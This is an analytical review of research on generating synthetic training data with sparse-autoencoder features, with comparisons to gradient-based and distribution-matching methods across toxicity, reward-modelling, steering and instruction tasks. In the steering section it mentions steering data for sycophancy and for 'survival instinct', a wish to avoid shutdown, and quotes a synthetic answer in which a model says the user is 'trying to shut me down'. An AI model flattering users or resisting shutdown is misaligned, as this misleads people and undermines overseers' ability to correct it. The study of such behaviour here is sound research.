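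Some of these judgements are debatable. A feature for cheating in exams counted as a sign of toxic intent, although the toxicity guideline covers crimes, harassment, self-harm and similar harms and does not mention cheating. When two graduate-level annotators checked a random sample of the selected features, they agreed that 84% to 86% were relevant and that 4% to 6% were not. They disagreed or were unsure about the rest.

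The missing features follow by subtraction. Let $F_{\text{anchor}}$ be the relevant features active in at least one anchor text and $F_{\text{seed}}$ those active in at least one seed text. Then

$$F_{\text{miss}} = F_{\text{anchor}} \setminus F_{\text{seed}}$$

Feature 286 is missing if one anchor text contains a suitable recipe and no seed text does. The coverage figures in the experiments appear to use a narrower version of feature activation coverage (FAC), the share of missing features that the new data activate. For example, the 81.78% reported for toxicity detection is 175 of 214 missing features.

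### From a missing feature to a training example

Given only a description, a generator may write something that never activates the feature. Li and colleagues therefore generate text in two steps:

1. The generator writes several candidates from the feature's description and passages. The autoencoder scores them, and the highest and lowest scorers form a contrastive pair.
2. The generator receives the pair and the description, and writes new candidates. The team discards those whose score does not exceed the threshold, ranks the rest by score and keeps the best.

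For feature 286, the stronger text in the pair might be a recipe with measured ingredients, and the weaker one might be a general discussion of Italian food. The pair gives the generator details that the feature's description leaves vague.

The default generator is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct itself. For the instruction-following task, it gets one prompt to write an instruction and another to answer that instruction in fewer than 600 words, with headings and bullet points. The published example for feature 286 is a request for five vegetarian dishes from around the world that take at most 30 minutes to make. The answer includes Moroccan baklava. According to the accompanying note, the answer meets every condition, but baklava usually takes more than 30 minutes just to bake. The filter measures activation, so it cannot catch such an error.

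A text can also pass the filter by copying the words that activate a feature, without giving a realistic example of the behaviour. One feature for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, responds to the words "Sure, I'd". In the synthetic example for it, an art historian says she hopes the model will validate her view, "perhaps acting like you are saying Sure, I'd be happy to agree." The phrase makes little sense in her message, but it contains the words that activate the feature.

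### The four tasks

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on four tasks. Much of the data came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from Anthropic. One part of the collection contains requests for help, and another, the red-team subset, contains attempts to provoke unsafe answers.

| Task | Existing training data | Anchor set | Missing features | Synthetic examples kept | Test set |
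|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | HH-RLHF, with help requests labelled safe and red-team requests labelled toxic | 8,637 HH-RLHF examples | 214 | 200 | ToxicChat, 2,853 messages |
| Reward modelling | HH-RLHF conversations with human preferences | 4,000 HH-RLHF conversations | 312 | 300 | RewardBench, 2,985 comparisons |
| Behaviour steering | Questions with two opposite answers | All examples judged relevant | 5 for sycophancy, 7 for survival instinct | 3 | Held-out questions of the same kind |
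| Instruction following | Instructions with responses | All examples judged relevant | 2,004 | 2,000 | AlpacaEval 2, 805 instructions |

The next table shows the main results. The full human dataset is the larger human-annotated collection for each task. The "best rival" row gives the highest score in each column among seven other methods of generating data, all limited to the same number of synthetic examples. Steering scores are differences in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

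| Training data | Toxicity (AUPRC) | Reward modelling (accuracy) | Sycophancy (control score) | Survival instinct (control score) | Instructions (adjusted win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.97 | 62.90 | 16.67 | −2.00 | 1.80 |
| Full human dataset | 49.59 | 71.21 | 28.00 | 14.00 | 7.21 |
| Best rival | 58.83 | 72.75 | 21.33 | 23.33 | 11.26 |
| FAC Synthesis | 62.60 | 76.22 | 40.67 | 40.00 | 20.27 |

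In the toxicity detection task, the model learns to recognise messages with harmful intent. Results are measured by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier that ranked messages at random would score about 7%, the share of toxic messages in the test. FAC Synthesis scored 3.8 points higher than SynAlign, the best competing method. SynAlign matches generated text to the distribution of real examples. The standard deviations are 4.4 points for FAC Synthesis and 3.8 for SynAlign, so this lead is uncertain. FAC Synthesis has a much larger lead over the full human dataset.

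A reward model predicts which of two responses people would prefer, so guessing would be right half the time. Developers use its scores in reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from ordinary chat, where accuracy rose from 67% to 94%, and safety, where it rose from 52% to 76%. Accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 68% to 63%.

The generator writes both responses in each pair and should put a specific flaw in the worse one. In one published pair about joining two strings in JavaScript, the preferred answer uses `+` and the rejected one uses `concat()`. Both answers are correct, so the pair teaches the reward model to prefer the more common style, which may be useful, but not to detect mistakes.

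Behaviour steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it answers. The vector is the average difference between the activations for two opposite answers, taken over all the training questions. The control score is the model's accuracy with the vector added minus its accuracy with the vector subtracted. A question counts as correct only if the model gives the right answer in both orders of the options, because models tend to prefer option A.

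These results are the least informative about distribution gaps. According to the project page of Li and colleagues, the team built the vectors directly from the synthetic data, without fine-tuning. They kept only three synthetic examples and gave the rival methods the same number. With so few examples, the scores vary widely, and the sycophancy baseline has a standard deviation of 38 points.

The survival-instinct data are also partly off topic. The guideline defines survival instinct as a wish to avoid being shut down, but one of the selected features responds to insults from users, such as "How incompetent are you?". The synthetic question for this feature repeats that insult and offers a choice between apologising and arguing back. In the second answer, the model complains that the user is "trying to shut me down", though the user never threatened to do so.

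**Instruction following.** In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer to each instruction with its own. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, which is the share of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a model without chat training, its win rate rose from 1.80% to 20.27%. Training on the full human dataset raised it to only 7.21%.

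### Two thousand examples against 300,000

MAGPIE is an earlier method in which a chat model writes its own instructions and answers from an empty prompt. Training Llama 3 8B on the original MAGPIE dataset of 300,000 examples gave an unadjusted win rate of 24.1%, compared with 21.4% for training on 2,000 examples from FAC Synthesis. Li and colleagues call these results comparable and point out that their dataset is 150 times smaller.

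When they limited MAGPIE to 2,000 examples, its win rate was 6.65%, so FAC Synthesis did about three times as well with the same amount of data. The claim about 150 times less data is harder to assess, because the comparison has no MAGPIE datasets between 2,000 and 300,000 examples. If MAGPIE had already reached 21% with 30,000 examples, FAC Synthesis would have needed only 15 times less data. The 24.1% also comes from the original MAGPIE paper, so the two models may differ in how they were trained as well as in their data.

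The 2,000 examples do not include the data needed to choose them. Training the autoencoder took 711,000 queries, and the anchor set is additional. A developer can reuse the autoencoder for other tasks on the same model without training it again. Li and colleagues have released their code and autoencoders for three models.

### Why toxicity detection has two scores

FAC Synthesis scores 62.60 in the main toxicity results but 49.12 in most of the follow-up experiments, because those experiments train less of the model. For the main results, Li and colleagues trained LoRA adapters throughout the model together with the classification head, the small final layer that turns activations into a toxicity score. In those follow-ups, they froze the model and trained only the head, which tests more directly whether the new data help to separate toxic from harmless messages using what the model already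 represents.

LoRA gave the highest score, and training all the parameters gave a lower one. The team attributes the lower score to overfitting, since the training set had only about 200 toxic messages. They kept about the same number of synthetic messages, so most of the toxic class may have been synthetic.

The baseline score is 38.97 in both the LoRA results and the frozen-model results, but every other dataset that appears in both scored at least 4 points higher with LoRA. The team may therefore have measured the baseline in only one setting. If so, part of the headline gain of 23.6 points could come from LoRA itself.

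Comparisons between methods do not have this problem, because each comparison uses the same setting for every method. With a frozen model, FAC Synthesis scored 49.12 and the best rival scored 45.43, both with standard deviations below 1 point. The lead is about the same size as with LoRA, but the evidence for it is much stronger.

### Does coverage cause the improvement?

Across the datasets in the toxicity comparison, coverage and AUPRC have a correlation of 0.95. For the other tasks, the correlation ranges from 0.72 to 0.88. Common measures of textual variety predict performance less well. The proportion of distinct words, for example, has a correlation of −0.58 with AUPRC, so datasets with a more varied vocabulary tend to produce worse classifiers.

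Each point in the correlation is a dataset made by one method, and the main results list only ten. With ten independent points, a correlation of 0.95 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.99. The methods also differ in more than coverage, including in how they prompt the generator. FAC Synthesis selects texts using the same activations that determine coverage, so it was almost certain to have the highest coverage. If its texts are better for some other reason, that improvement will still strengthen the correlation between coverage and performance.

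In a more direct test, Li and colleagues generated data for 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the missing toxicity features, first with one example per feature and then with a fixed total of 200 examples. Scores rose at every step in both versions. With one example per feature and a frozen model, AUPRC was 45.60 at 30%, 46.62 at 60% and 49.12 at 100%.

Keeping the total at 200 examples separates the effect of covering more features from the effect of adding more examples. At 30%, the 200 examples cover 64 features about three times each, and training on them scored only 0.5 points higher than training on one example per feature. Spreading the 200 examples over all the features added about 3 points more. This is the paper's best evidence that breadth matters, although the first 30% of the features accounted for about two thirds of the total gain over the baseline.

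The test shows that it helps to cover more topics, but not that an autoencoder has to choose them. Two other comparisons, both with LoRA, address that question:

| How the topics were chosen | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Baseline, no added data | 38.97 |
| Gaps between clusters of similar texts | 45.57 |
| Random autoencoder features | 50.61 |
| Missing, task-relevant features | 62.60 |

The clusters group texts by their raw activations, without an autoencoder. Examples written for random features give about half of the full gain. The other half comes from choosing features that are both relevant to toxicity and missing from the seed set, but this comparison does not show how much each property contributes. Testing examples written for relevant features that the seed set already covers would separate the two. If those examples scored close to 62.60, relevance would explain the result and the search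 for missing features would add little.

The result for the full human dataset is hard to explain by coverage alone. The toxicity anchor set is a 10% sample of HH-RLHF. If the full dataset includes that sample, it activates every feature in the anchor set, so its coverage is 100%. Yet its AUPRC was 49.59, 13 points below FAC Synthesis, which had 82% coverage. Random features did about as well as the full dataset.

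Style may account for some of this. The generator is told to write short, casual messages with slang and small grammatical mistakes, as people might type them to a chatbot. ToxicChat, the test set, consists of real messages to chatbots, so the synthetic messages could resemble it more closely than the red-team conversations do, regardless of which features the synthetic ones activate.

Li and colleagues also deliberately added errors to their pipeline to measure the effect. When they gave 20% of the features the wrong descriptions, coverage fell from 81.8% to 70.6% and AUPRC fell from 62.60 to 58.85. When they reversed 20% of the relevance judgements, coverage fell to 72.9% and AUPRC to 59.69. In both cases, AUPRC fell by about a third of a point for each point of coverage lost.

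MAGPIE has a coverage of 49.5% and an AUPRC of 44.2. Between MAGPIE and FAC Synthesis, the corresponding figure is nearly 0.6. The scores are noisy, so these rates are rough, but the difference between them suggests that coverage explains only part of FAC Synthesis's advantage over other methods.

In a further experiment, the team ran the procedure twice. After the first round, AUPRC was 61.08 and 113 features were still missing. The second round's data activated 72 of them, and AUPRC rose to 64.18. The second round also added more data and training, either of which could have contributed to the increase.

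### How the generation settings matter

The two-step method activates more of the missing features than a single prompt without a contrastive pair:

| Activation threshold | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 of 214 | 175 of 214 |
| 1 | 88 of 214 | 98 of 214 |
| 2 | 68 of 214 | 87 of 214 |

These counts are converted from percentages for toxicity detection. They show that the pair improves coverage, but they don't measure how much it improves the classifier. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. With the two-step method, the same texts have 82% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 41% at a threshold of 2.

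The threshold also determines which features count as missing. Raising it from 1 to 2 leaves the number of missing toxicity features at about 110, but AUPRC rises. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the removal of texts that express their feature only weakly, so a feature's strength in the new text seems to matter as well as its presence. At a threshold of 4, few features count as missing and AUPRC drops.

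With a frozen model, adding a second example of each missing feature raised AUPRC only from 49.12 to 49.16. AUPRC kept rising up to five examples per feature, but with diminishing returns for each added example.

The choice of generator mattered much more. Temperature controls how randomly the generator picks its words, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the best result at 0.8, with lower scores for both more predictable and more random text. GPT-4o mini gave about 45 at every temperature:

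| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 46.71 | 44.86 |
| 0.6 | 47.80 | 44.88 |
| 0.8 | 49.12 | 44.90 |
| 1.0 | 47.71 | 45.04 |
| 1.2 | 46.40 | 44.55 |

With GPT-4o mini as the generator, FAC Synthesis scores slightly below the best rival method's 45.43, so its advantage in this setting depends on which model writes the examples. The team attributes this to a generator from the same model as the classifier producing more suitable text. GPT-4o mini may also be less likely to write openly toxic messages, which would weaken the features the examples are meant to contain.

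The autoencoder's settings made less difference. Doubling the number of features from 65,536 to 131,072 left AUPRC almost unchanged at 62.67, and cutting the number to 16,384 lowered AUPRC to 59.74. Keeping 10 or 40 features per token instead of 20 changed AUPRC by at most 1 point. Reading activations from layer 24 instead of layer 16 lowered AUPRC by about 3.5 points.

### Transfer between models

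Li and colleagues tested whether the data suit only the model whose features they came from. They used Llama's missing features and the text it generated to train classifiers from three model families, freezing the models and training only the classification heads.

| Model | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.97 | 49.12 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 27.66 | 47.23 |
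| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 51.44 | 68.20 |

Llama gained the least, although the examples were written for its gaps. The team then tried every combination of three models as the feature source, the generator and the classifier. Qwen gained 1.6 to 5.1 points more from Llama's features than from its own, whichever model generated the text. Llama did best with Mistral's features.

The experiment shows that the data transfer between the three model families, but not that the families share a feature space, as Li and colleagues conclude. Only English text passes from one model to another, and a message about robbing a house can teach any classifier something about burglary, however that classifier represents it. Showing that the features are shared would require matching them directly, for example by checking whether features in two models activate on the same passages.

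Transfer of the data is the more useful result for developers, because they can build one dataset and use it for several models. But it also weakens the case for measuring gaps inside the model being trained. If another model's list of missing features works as well or better, it may mainly be a list of topics missing from the seed set. Qwen's own features may have worked less well because Qwen has fewer features for explicitly toxic content than the other two models, which makes its list of topics less complete.

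### How close the data lie to the tests

An anchor set that resembles the test would reveal which topics the test contains. Li and colleagues point out that none of their anchor sets overlap with the test sets. For toxicity detection and reward modelling, the anchors also come from a different source than the tests, so they are less likely to reveal the tests' topics.

The team used their knowledge of the tests in two other ways. Their guideline for selecting instruction-following features states that AlpacaEval 2 favours direct answers over long or rambling ones, so they decided which features were relevant based on what the test is known to reward. For steering, they designed the generation prompts to match the format of published evaluations of the same behaviours. Methods that generate general-purpose instructions have neither advantage.

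Writing examples to match a known target is legitimate when the developer wants to do well on that target. A company building a toxicity filter for a chatbot should generate messages that look like chatbot messages. But part of the lead over general methods may come from matching the examples to the test, so a developer who cannot describe the target as precisely should expect a smaller gain.

### Reasoning and code

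The gains almost disappear on tasks that require long reasoning, such as the GSM8K arithmetic problems. They were also small on LiveCodeBench, which tests whether a model can write working programs. Llama stayed at 12.21%, Mistral rose from 6.87% to 8.40%, and Qwen rose from 10.69% to 11.45%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 131 problems, which would mean that Mistral solved two more problems, Qwen solved one more, and Llama solved the same number as before.

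Li and colleagues suspect that features from a single layer miss patterns spread over many layers. Another possible explanation is that Llama, the generator, is weak at programming. For toxicity detection, it only has to write a clearly toxic message, and the label is correct by design. For a programming problem, it has to write a working solution, and it solves about one in eight of the LiveCodeBench problems. Even with an autoencoder that read every layer, finding a missing kind of problem would be of little use if the generator could not solve it.

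## Other ways to decide what a dataset lacks

FAC Synthesis finds gaps by counting SAE features. A developer who counts something else will find different gaps in the same dataset and add different examples. Researchers have mainly used four units, which are words and short word sequences, sentence embeddings, gradients, and SAE features. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers produced by a model trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The gradient of a training example is the direction in which training on it would move a model's parameters.

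### One problem and its nearest neighbours

*Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) searches its data for the problem most similar to one from GSM8K, once by embedding and once by gradient. In the GSM8K problem, Jenny has 6 Pokemon cards, Orlando has 2 more than Jenny, Richard has three times as many as Orlando, and the question is how many they have in all. The most similar problem by embedding is also about Pokemon cards, which Rex divides among himself and three siblings. The most similar problem by gradient is about lemons, but its solution has the same structure as the original's. Levi has 5 lemons, Jayden has 6 more, two other people have multiples of that, and the question is again the total.

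The original problem shares seven two-word sequences with the lemon problem and four with the other card problem, so counting shared sequences picks the lemon problem, as the gradient does. But most of the seven come from the closing question, "do they have in all". Rewording that question would remove that overlap without changing the arithmetic.

| Unit | What makes a text new | What the unit misses | A pair of texts it misjudges |
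|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | New wording | Shared meaning | "How do I open a lock without a key?" and "Ways to get past a bolted door" look unrelated |
| Embeddings | A new subject or tone | The method of solution | The two card problems look alike |
| Gradients | A new effect on the parameters | Whether the model has anything left to learn | A problem the model has mastered and one it has not can look equally new |
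| SAE features | A new pattern in the activations | How the patterns combine | "Ann owes Bob 5 dollars" and "Bob owes Ann 5 dollars" probably look alike |

### Measuring diversity with gradients

Jung and colleagues start from a standard approximation. If a model with parameters $\theta$ takes one small training step on example $z$, the loss on another example $z'$ falls by roughly

$$\eta\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla \ell(z';\theta)$$

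where $\eta$ is the step size. Training on $z$ therefore helps with $z'$ when their gradients point the same way. If the developer does not know which $z'$ will matter, training examples whose gradients point in many directions should help with more of them.

Their measure, G-Vendi, computes each example's gradient with a small existing model, Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct. It scales every gradient to length 1 and compresses it to 1,024 numbers by a random projection. The dot products between all pairs of gradients, divided by the number of examples, form a table with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the score is

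$$\text{G-Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is roughly the number of distinct gradient directions in the dataset. Three examples with unrelated gradients score 3, and three identical ones score 1. If two are identical and the third is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3 and the score is 1.89.

This formula can't detect how much the model would learn from an example, because it scales every gradient to length 1. It also can't distinguish two examples with exactly opposite gradients from two identical examples. Both pairs score 1, although opposite gradients push the model's parameters in opposite directions.

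To test G-Vendi, the team generated 1.5 million maths problems with solutions and 1.5 million examples of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They drew about 300 subsets of varying diversity, trained a small model on each and tested it on benchmarks unlike the training data. They used the same generator and prompts for every example in a task, so quality varied little between subsets.

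Models trained on 10,000 diverse examples often did better on the unfamiliar benchmarks than models trained on 100,000 less diverse ones. Size mattered more than diversity on held-out problems like those in the training data, so a developer whose target closely resembles the existing data has less to gain from this kind of diversity.

In a further experiment, embeddings and gradients disagreed about which of two datasets was more diverse. The team made one dataset by prompting a generator with 10,000 example problems and only 100 personas (short descriptions of a person, used to vary the text), and the other with 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. The dataset with many personas scored higher on the embedding measure (24.5 against 22.0), while the one with many example problems scored higher on G-Vendi, the gradient measure (63.2 against 51.9). Training on 10,000 examples from the dataset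 with many example problems gave far better results on unfamiliar benchmarks, with a relative score of 55 against 38.

### Generating data for sparse regions

Prismatic Synthesis uses the same gradients to decide which new examples to keep:

1. It groups the existing examples into clusters by gradient. The number of clusters is 1% of the number of examples, so 94,000 problems give 940 clusters.
2. A language model writes new problems, with five existing ones in its prompt as examples.
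3. The method keeps a new problem only if it falls in the smaller half of the clusters, adds it to the pool, and starts again.

For the maths dataset, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote three solutions to each new problem, and the team kept the problem only if at least two answers agreed, which left 1 million problems. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on them averaged 75.3% on seven maths benchmarks. DeepSeek's model of the same size, trained on solutions from a 671-billion-parameter model, averaged 72.8%. Training on the NLI dataset of 515,000 examples gave an average of 74.3%, compared with 66.2% for a mixture of existing datasets almost twice as large.

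These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the gradients, because the datasets also differ in their problems, filters and generators. A more controlled comparison used up to 100,000 synthetic maths problems. Plain generation and generation with personas both stopped improving the model between 50,000 and 100,000 problems, while Prismatic Synthesis kept improving it. With fewer than 5,000 problems, personas worked best, so the advantage of gradients appears only in larger datasets.

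Here, unlike in FAC Synthesis, a cluster is "under-represented" if it is sparse compared with the other clusters, whether or not the target distribution contains many examples of that kind. The method uses no anchor set, which is useful when nobody can describe the target, but effort may go to problems that no user will ask about. Jung and colleagues propose adding the target to the measure in future work.

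Clustering also cannot reveal regions with no examples, because every cluster contains at least one existing example. A kind of problem missing from the dataset can enter the pool only if the generator happens to write one and it is assigned to a sparse cluster.

### Matching the proportions of real data

*Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching* (Ren, Jia and colleagues, 2025) defines the best dataset as the one closest to the distribution on which the model will be evaluated. Its method, SynAlign, uses sentence embeddings to make synthetic texts resemble a sample of real ones, including in features that generators tend to leave out, such as typos and unfinished sentences.

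SynAlign first chooses which real texts to show the generator. Every text starts with an uncertainty of 1. It picks the most uncertain text and its nearest neighbours, sets their uncertainty to 0 and lowers the uncertainty of similar texts, so the next pick comes from a different part of the data. The generator then summarises the attributes of the chosen texts and writes new texts from the summary. For product reviews, the attributes might be the product, the reviewer's experience with it and the writing style.

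The last step corrects the proportions. SynAlign gives each synthetic text a weight $\omega_j$ and adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta\cdot e_i-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\omega_j\,\theta\cdot e'_j\right\|^2$$

Here $e_i$ and $e'_j$ are the embeddings of the $N$ real and $M$ synthetic texts, and $\theta$ is a random projection. The method then resamples the synthetic texts according to their weights. If half of the synthetic messages are about refunds but only 15% of the real ones are, the refund messages should get lower weights. FAC does not measure this kind of imbalance.

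Because the projections are linear, the formula compares only the average embeddings. Suppose one number in the embedding represents tone, and half the real reviews are angry (−1) and half are delighted (+1). A synthetic set of only neutral reviews (0) has the same average, so it would count as a perfect match. The step that chooses varied examples makes this less likely, but the weights cannot correct it.

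SynAlign also treats the real dataset as the target. If that dataset contains no messages about closing an account, the synthetic data will lack them too. The method can therefore make synthetic text more like real text, but a developer needs to compare the real data with a broader sample to find what they lack.

### Choosing from existing data

SAE features can also guide selection from data a developer already has. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes a greedy method that goes through a dataset from the longest instruction to the shortest. It selects each example that activates at least one feature not yet covered by earlier selections. When no remaining example adds a feature, the method clears the list of covered features and starts another pass.

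A second method, meant for larger selections, takes an example if it activates less than 80% of the features covered so far. As published, this rule soon excludes almost nothing. Once the earlier choices cover 10,000 features, a text that activates 500 of them activates only 5% of the total. The method would then mostly take the longest instructions. However, its scores differ enough from those of the longest-instruction baseline to suggest that the team's code differs from the published algorithm.

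The next table gives results for Llama 2 13B after training on selections from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which the model exactly followed every instruction, such as to use a keyword at least three times.

| Selection method | 1,000 examples | 3,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, greedy | 26.8 | 29.8 | 27.0 |
| SAE features, similarity | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.0 |
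| Embedding similarity | 21.6 | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| Longest instructions | 18.3 | 30.3 | 27.4 |
| Longest responses | 19.4 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The greedy method clearly leads with 1,000 examples, but taking the longest instructions works slightly better with 3,000. Training on all 52,000 gives 36.2%, more than any selection. With WizardLM, a dataset of 70,000 more complex instructions, 3,000 examples from the greedy method gave 34.8%, close to the full set's 35.5%. Comparisons across sizes are less reliable because the team trained for 15 epochs on the smaller selections, 5 on the 5,000 examples and 3 on the full data.

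Text length complicates every measure that counts features. In the Alpaca data, the number of active features correlates with text length at 0.92. The Meta team use this correlation to explain why selecting long responses is a strong baseline, but it also means that a dataset can gain coverage by containing longer texts. FAC has the same weakness, because it counts a feature as covered if the feature is active at even one token, and a longer text has more tokens.

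Selecting examples from a dataset can improve its balance but cannot add what it lacks. If none of the 52,000 instructions is in Welsh, every subset of them will lack Welsh too. Li and colleagues give this limitation as a reason for generating new examples.

In reinforcement learning, the order of the data matters as well as its content. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to decide which problems to train on, when to present them and which to batch together. Its method, SAERL, combines two of the units. A problem's feature activations indicate which parts of the model it engages, and its gradient, projected onto the features, indicates how training would change those parts. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SAERL raised average accuracy by 3.1% over a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and reached a target accuracy in 42% fewer steps.

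FAC Synthesis performed weakly on mathematics, but SAERL's success suggests that SAE features may still be informative enough to organise existing maths problems, even if writing new ones for missing features helps little. SAERL also uses gradients, though, so its success doesn't show that SAE features are enough on their own.

### Which measure predicts performance?

The studies by Jung and by Li each report how well several measures predict a trained model's score. Their correlations in the table are not directly comparable, because those from Jung's study are between ranks and those from Li's are between the values themselves.

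| Measure | Maths (Jung and colleagues) | NLI (Jung and colleagues) | Toxicity (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pair entropy | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.75 | 0.84 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Gradients (G-Vendi) | 0.90 | 0.89 | – |
| SAE features (FAC) | – | – | 0.93 |

Embeddings predicted performance fairly well when Jung and colleagues compared subsets of a single pool, but poorly when Li and colleagues compared datasets produced by different methods, probably because those datasets also differ in quality and style. Jung and colleagues warn that even G-Vendi cannot rank two datasets of unrelated origin.

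How a measure summarises its units also matters. In the toxicity study, the entropy of word pairs correlated positively with performance, but the proportion of distinct word pairs correlated negatively (−0.33). Grammatical variety, measured by distinct pairs of parts of speech, also correlated negatively (−0.66). These figures are imprecise because they come from ten datasets. With that number, a correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9.

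FAC measures coverage of an anchor set and counts only task-relevant features, whereas the other measures describe variety in general. This gives FAC an advantage in the comparison that doesn't come from using autoencoders. A fairer test would compare FAC with the share of the anchor set's relevant word pairs, or relevant clusters, that each dataset contains. Li and colleagues also leave out G-Vendi, so neither study shows whether FAC or G-Vendi predicts better.

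They do compare SynAlign and Prismatic Synthesis, with mixed results. On toxicity detection, SynAlign scored higher with LoRA (58.8 to 52.1), and Prismatic Synthesis scored higher with a frozen model (45.4 to 42.7). FAC Synthesis beat both in each setting, but every method was limited to about 200 examples, far fewer than in the tests where Prismatic Synthesis showed its advantage. On the reasoning questions in the reward-modelling test, SynAlign scored 75.8% with LoRA, and the other two methods scored about 62.6%.

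### SAE features against clusters of embeddings

Li and colleagues also argue formally for using SAE features rather than clusters. They assign each feature to the cluster where it occurs most often in the anchor set. Suppose the features for burglary and for cheating in exams both belong to a cluster about avoiding getting caught. If the new data contain only burglary, the cluster will still have data in it, so a developer who checks clusters will conclude that both topics are present. Checking features would show that cheating is missing.

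The example shows a real danger of coarse units, but the formal result is true by definition. It assumes that SAE features are what a dataset needs to cover, so counting features measures coverage exactly and counting any other unit can only approximate it. If it had assumed clusters instead, counting features would be the approximation. Using more clusters could also separate burglary from cheating.

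The toxicity detection experiment is more informative. Examples written for random SAE features scored 5 points higher than examples written for gaps between clusters. Examples written for missing, relevant features had a larger lead, but they also benefited from the relevance ratings, so the 5-point lead is a better estimate of what the SAE contributes. That estimate is uncertain, because other results in the same setting have standard deviations of about 4 points.

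### How much depends on the autoencoder

*Less is Enough* and the Meta study both use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to find features, but with very different autoencoders:

| | Li and colleagues | Yang and colleagues (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 16, the middle | The last |
| Number of features | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| Features kept per token | 20 | 128 |
| Training text | 113 million tokens of chat queries | 10 billion tokens of web text |
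| Activation needed to count | Above 0 | Above 10 |

The same text in the same model would therefore produce two different lists of active features. Coverage can change with the number of features alone. If a small autoencoder has one feature for theft, a dataset about burglary covers it completely. If a larger autoencoder has separate features for burglary, shoplifting and fraud, the same dataset covers a third of them.

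Li and colleagues reply that performance barely depends on the number of features or the number kept per token, although a later layer did worse. But similar scores are weak evidence that the autoencoders found the same gaps, because the score can hold steady while the list of missing features changes substantially. When the team reversed 20% of the relevance judgements, the new list had only 67% overlap with the original (the features on both lists as a share of those on either), yet AUPRC fell by less than 3 points.

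The autoencoder's training text may matter more. An autoencoder learns features that help it reconstruct the text it sees. Refusals and requests to change an answer's tone are rare on the web, so an autoencoder trained on web pages might not give them separate features. A dataset could then lack refusals without the developer noticing. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by training on chat data, but they use about 90 times fewer tokens and train only on users' queries, even though they also use the autoencoder to score assistants' responses. Their training text includes HH-RLHF, the source of two of their anchor sets. This should help the autoencoder represent those sets, but not targets of a different kind.

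In the Meta study, features from web text gave the best selection of 1,000 Alpaca examples, which is some evidence that such features can be useful for chat data. The study does not show that they represent chat as well as features from chat text would. Li and colleagues varied the size, sparsity and layer of their autoencoder but not its training text. A direct test would be to train one autoencoder on each kind of text, keep everything else the same, and compare the gaps found with each.

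The labels can also be wrong. Humans checked GPT-4o mini's judgements only for features it had accepted as relevant, so the check gives little evidence about relevant features that the model wrongly rejected. Those features would never reach the list of gaps. The Meta team's selection avoids this risk because it depends only on whether two texts activate the same feature, not on what the feature means.

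Labels are more useful for generation, because a generator can be prompted with a description of what to write. *Follow the Features* (2026), another paper on using SAEs to guide instruction tuning, cites evidence that features correspond to individual concepts and have causal effects in the model. Gradient clusters are harder to describe. Jung and colleagues found shared reasoning strategies in some of them but could not easily interpret many others. Prismatic Synthesis therefore cannot request an example for a particular sparse cluster, so it generates problems first and discards those that fall outside the sparse clusters.

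## What a generator can add, and what it distorts

FAC Synthesis, Prismatic Synthesis and SynAlign all use a language model to write the examples that a dataset lacks. If a company's data contain no refund requests, the generator has to base its examples of them on some other source. That source limits how much the new examples can teach, and the generator's tendencies also change the data in unintended ways.

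### The objection from information theory

Suppose a company has 100 customer messages and wants to estimate what share of its customers write about refunds. If the true share is 15%, the estimate has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. The company then fits a generator to the 100 messages and samples 10,000 new ones. The usual formula now gives a standard error of 0.36 points, but the estimate is no better. If messages about refunds happened to make up 10% of the original sample, they will make up about 10% of the synthetic one.

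The general result is the data processing inequality. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) states it for Fisher information, which measures how precisely a dataset can determine an unknown quantity $\theta$. If $X$ is the real data and $\tilde{X}$ is any number of samples from a generator fitted to $X$ alone, then

$$\mathcal{I}_{\tilde{X}}(\theta) \le \mathcal{I}_{X}(\theta)$$

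The paper compares sampling from the generator to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no resolution. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves the same inequality and notes that the synthetic data may contain far less information than the original. For example, a generator that ignores its training data produces samples with no information about $\theta$.

Synthetic samples can still improve a model in this situation, but only by regularising it. A generator fitted to a few noisy examples smooths out some of the noise, much as a penalty on large weights does. The model then makes better use of the information it already had.

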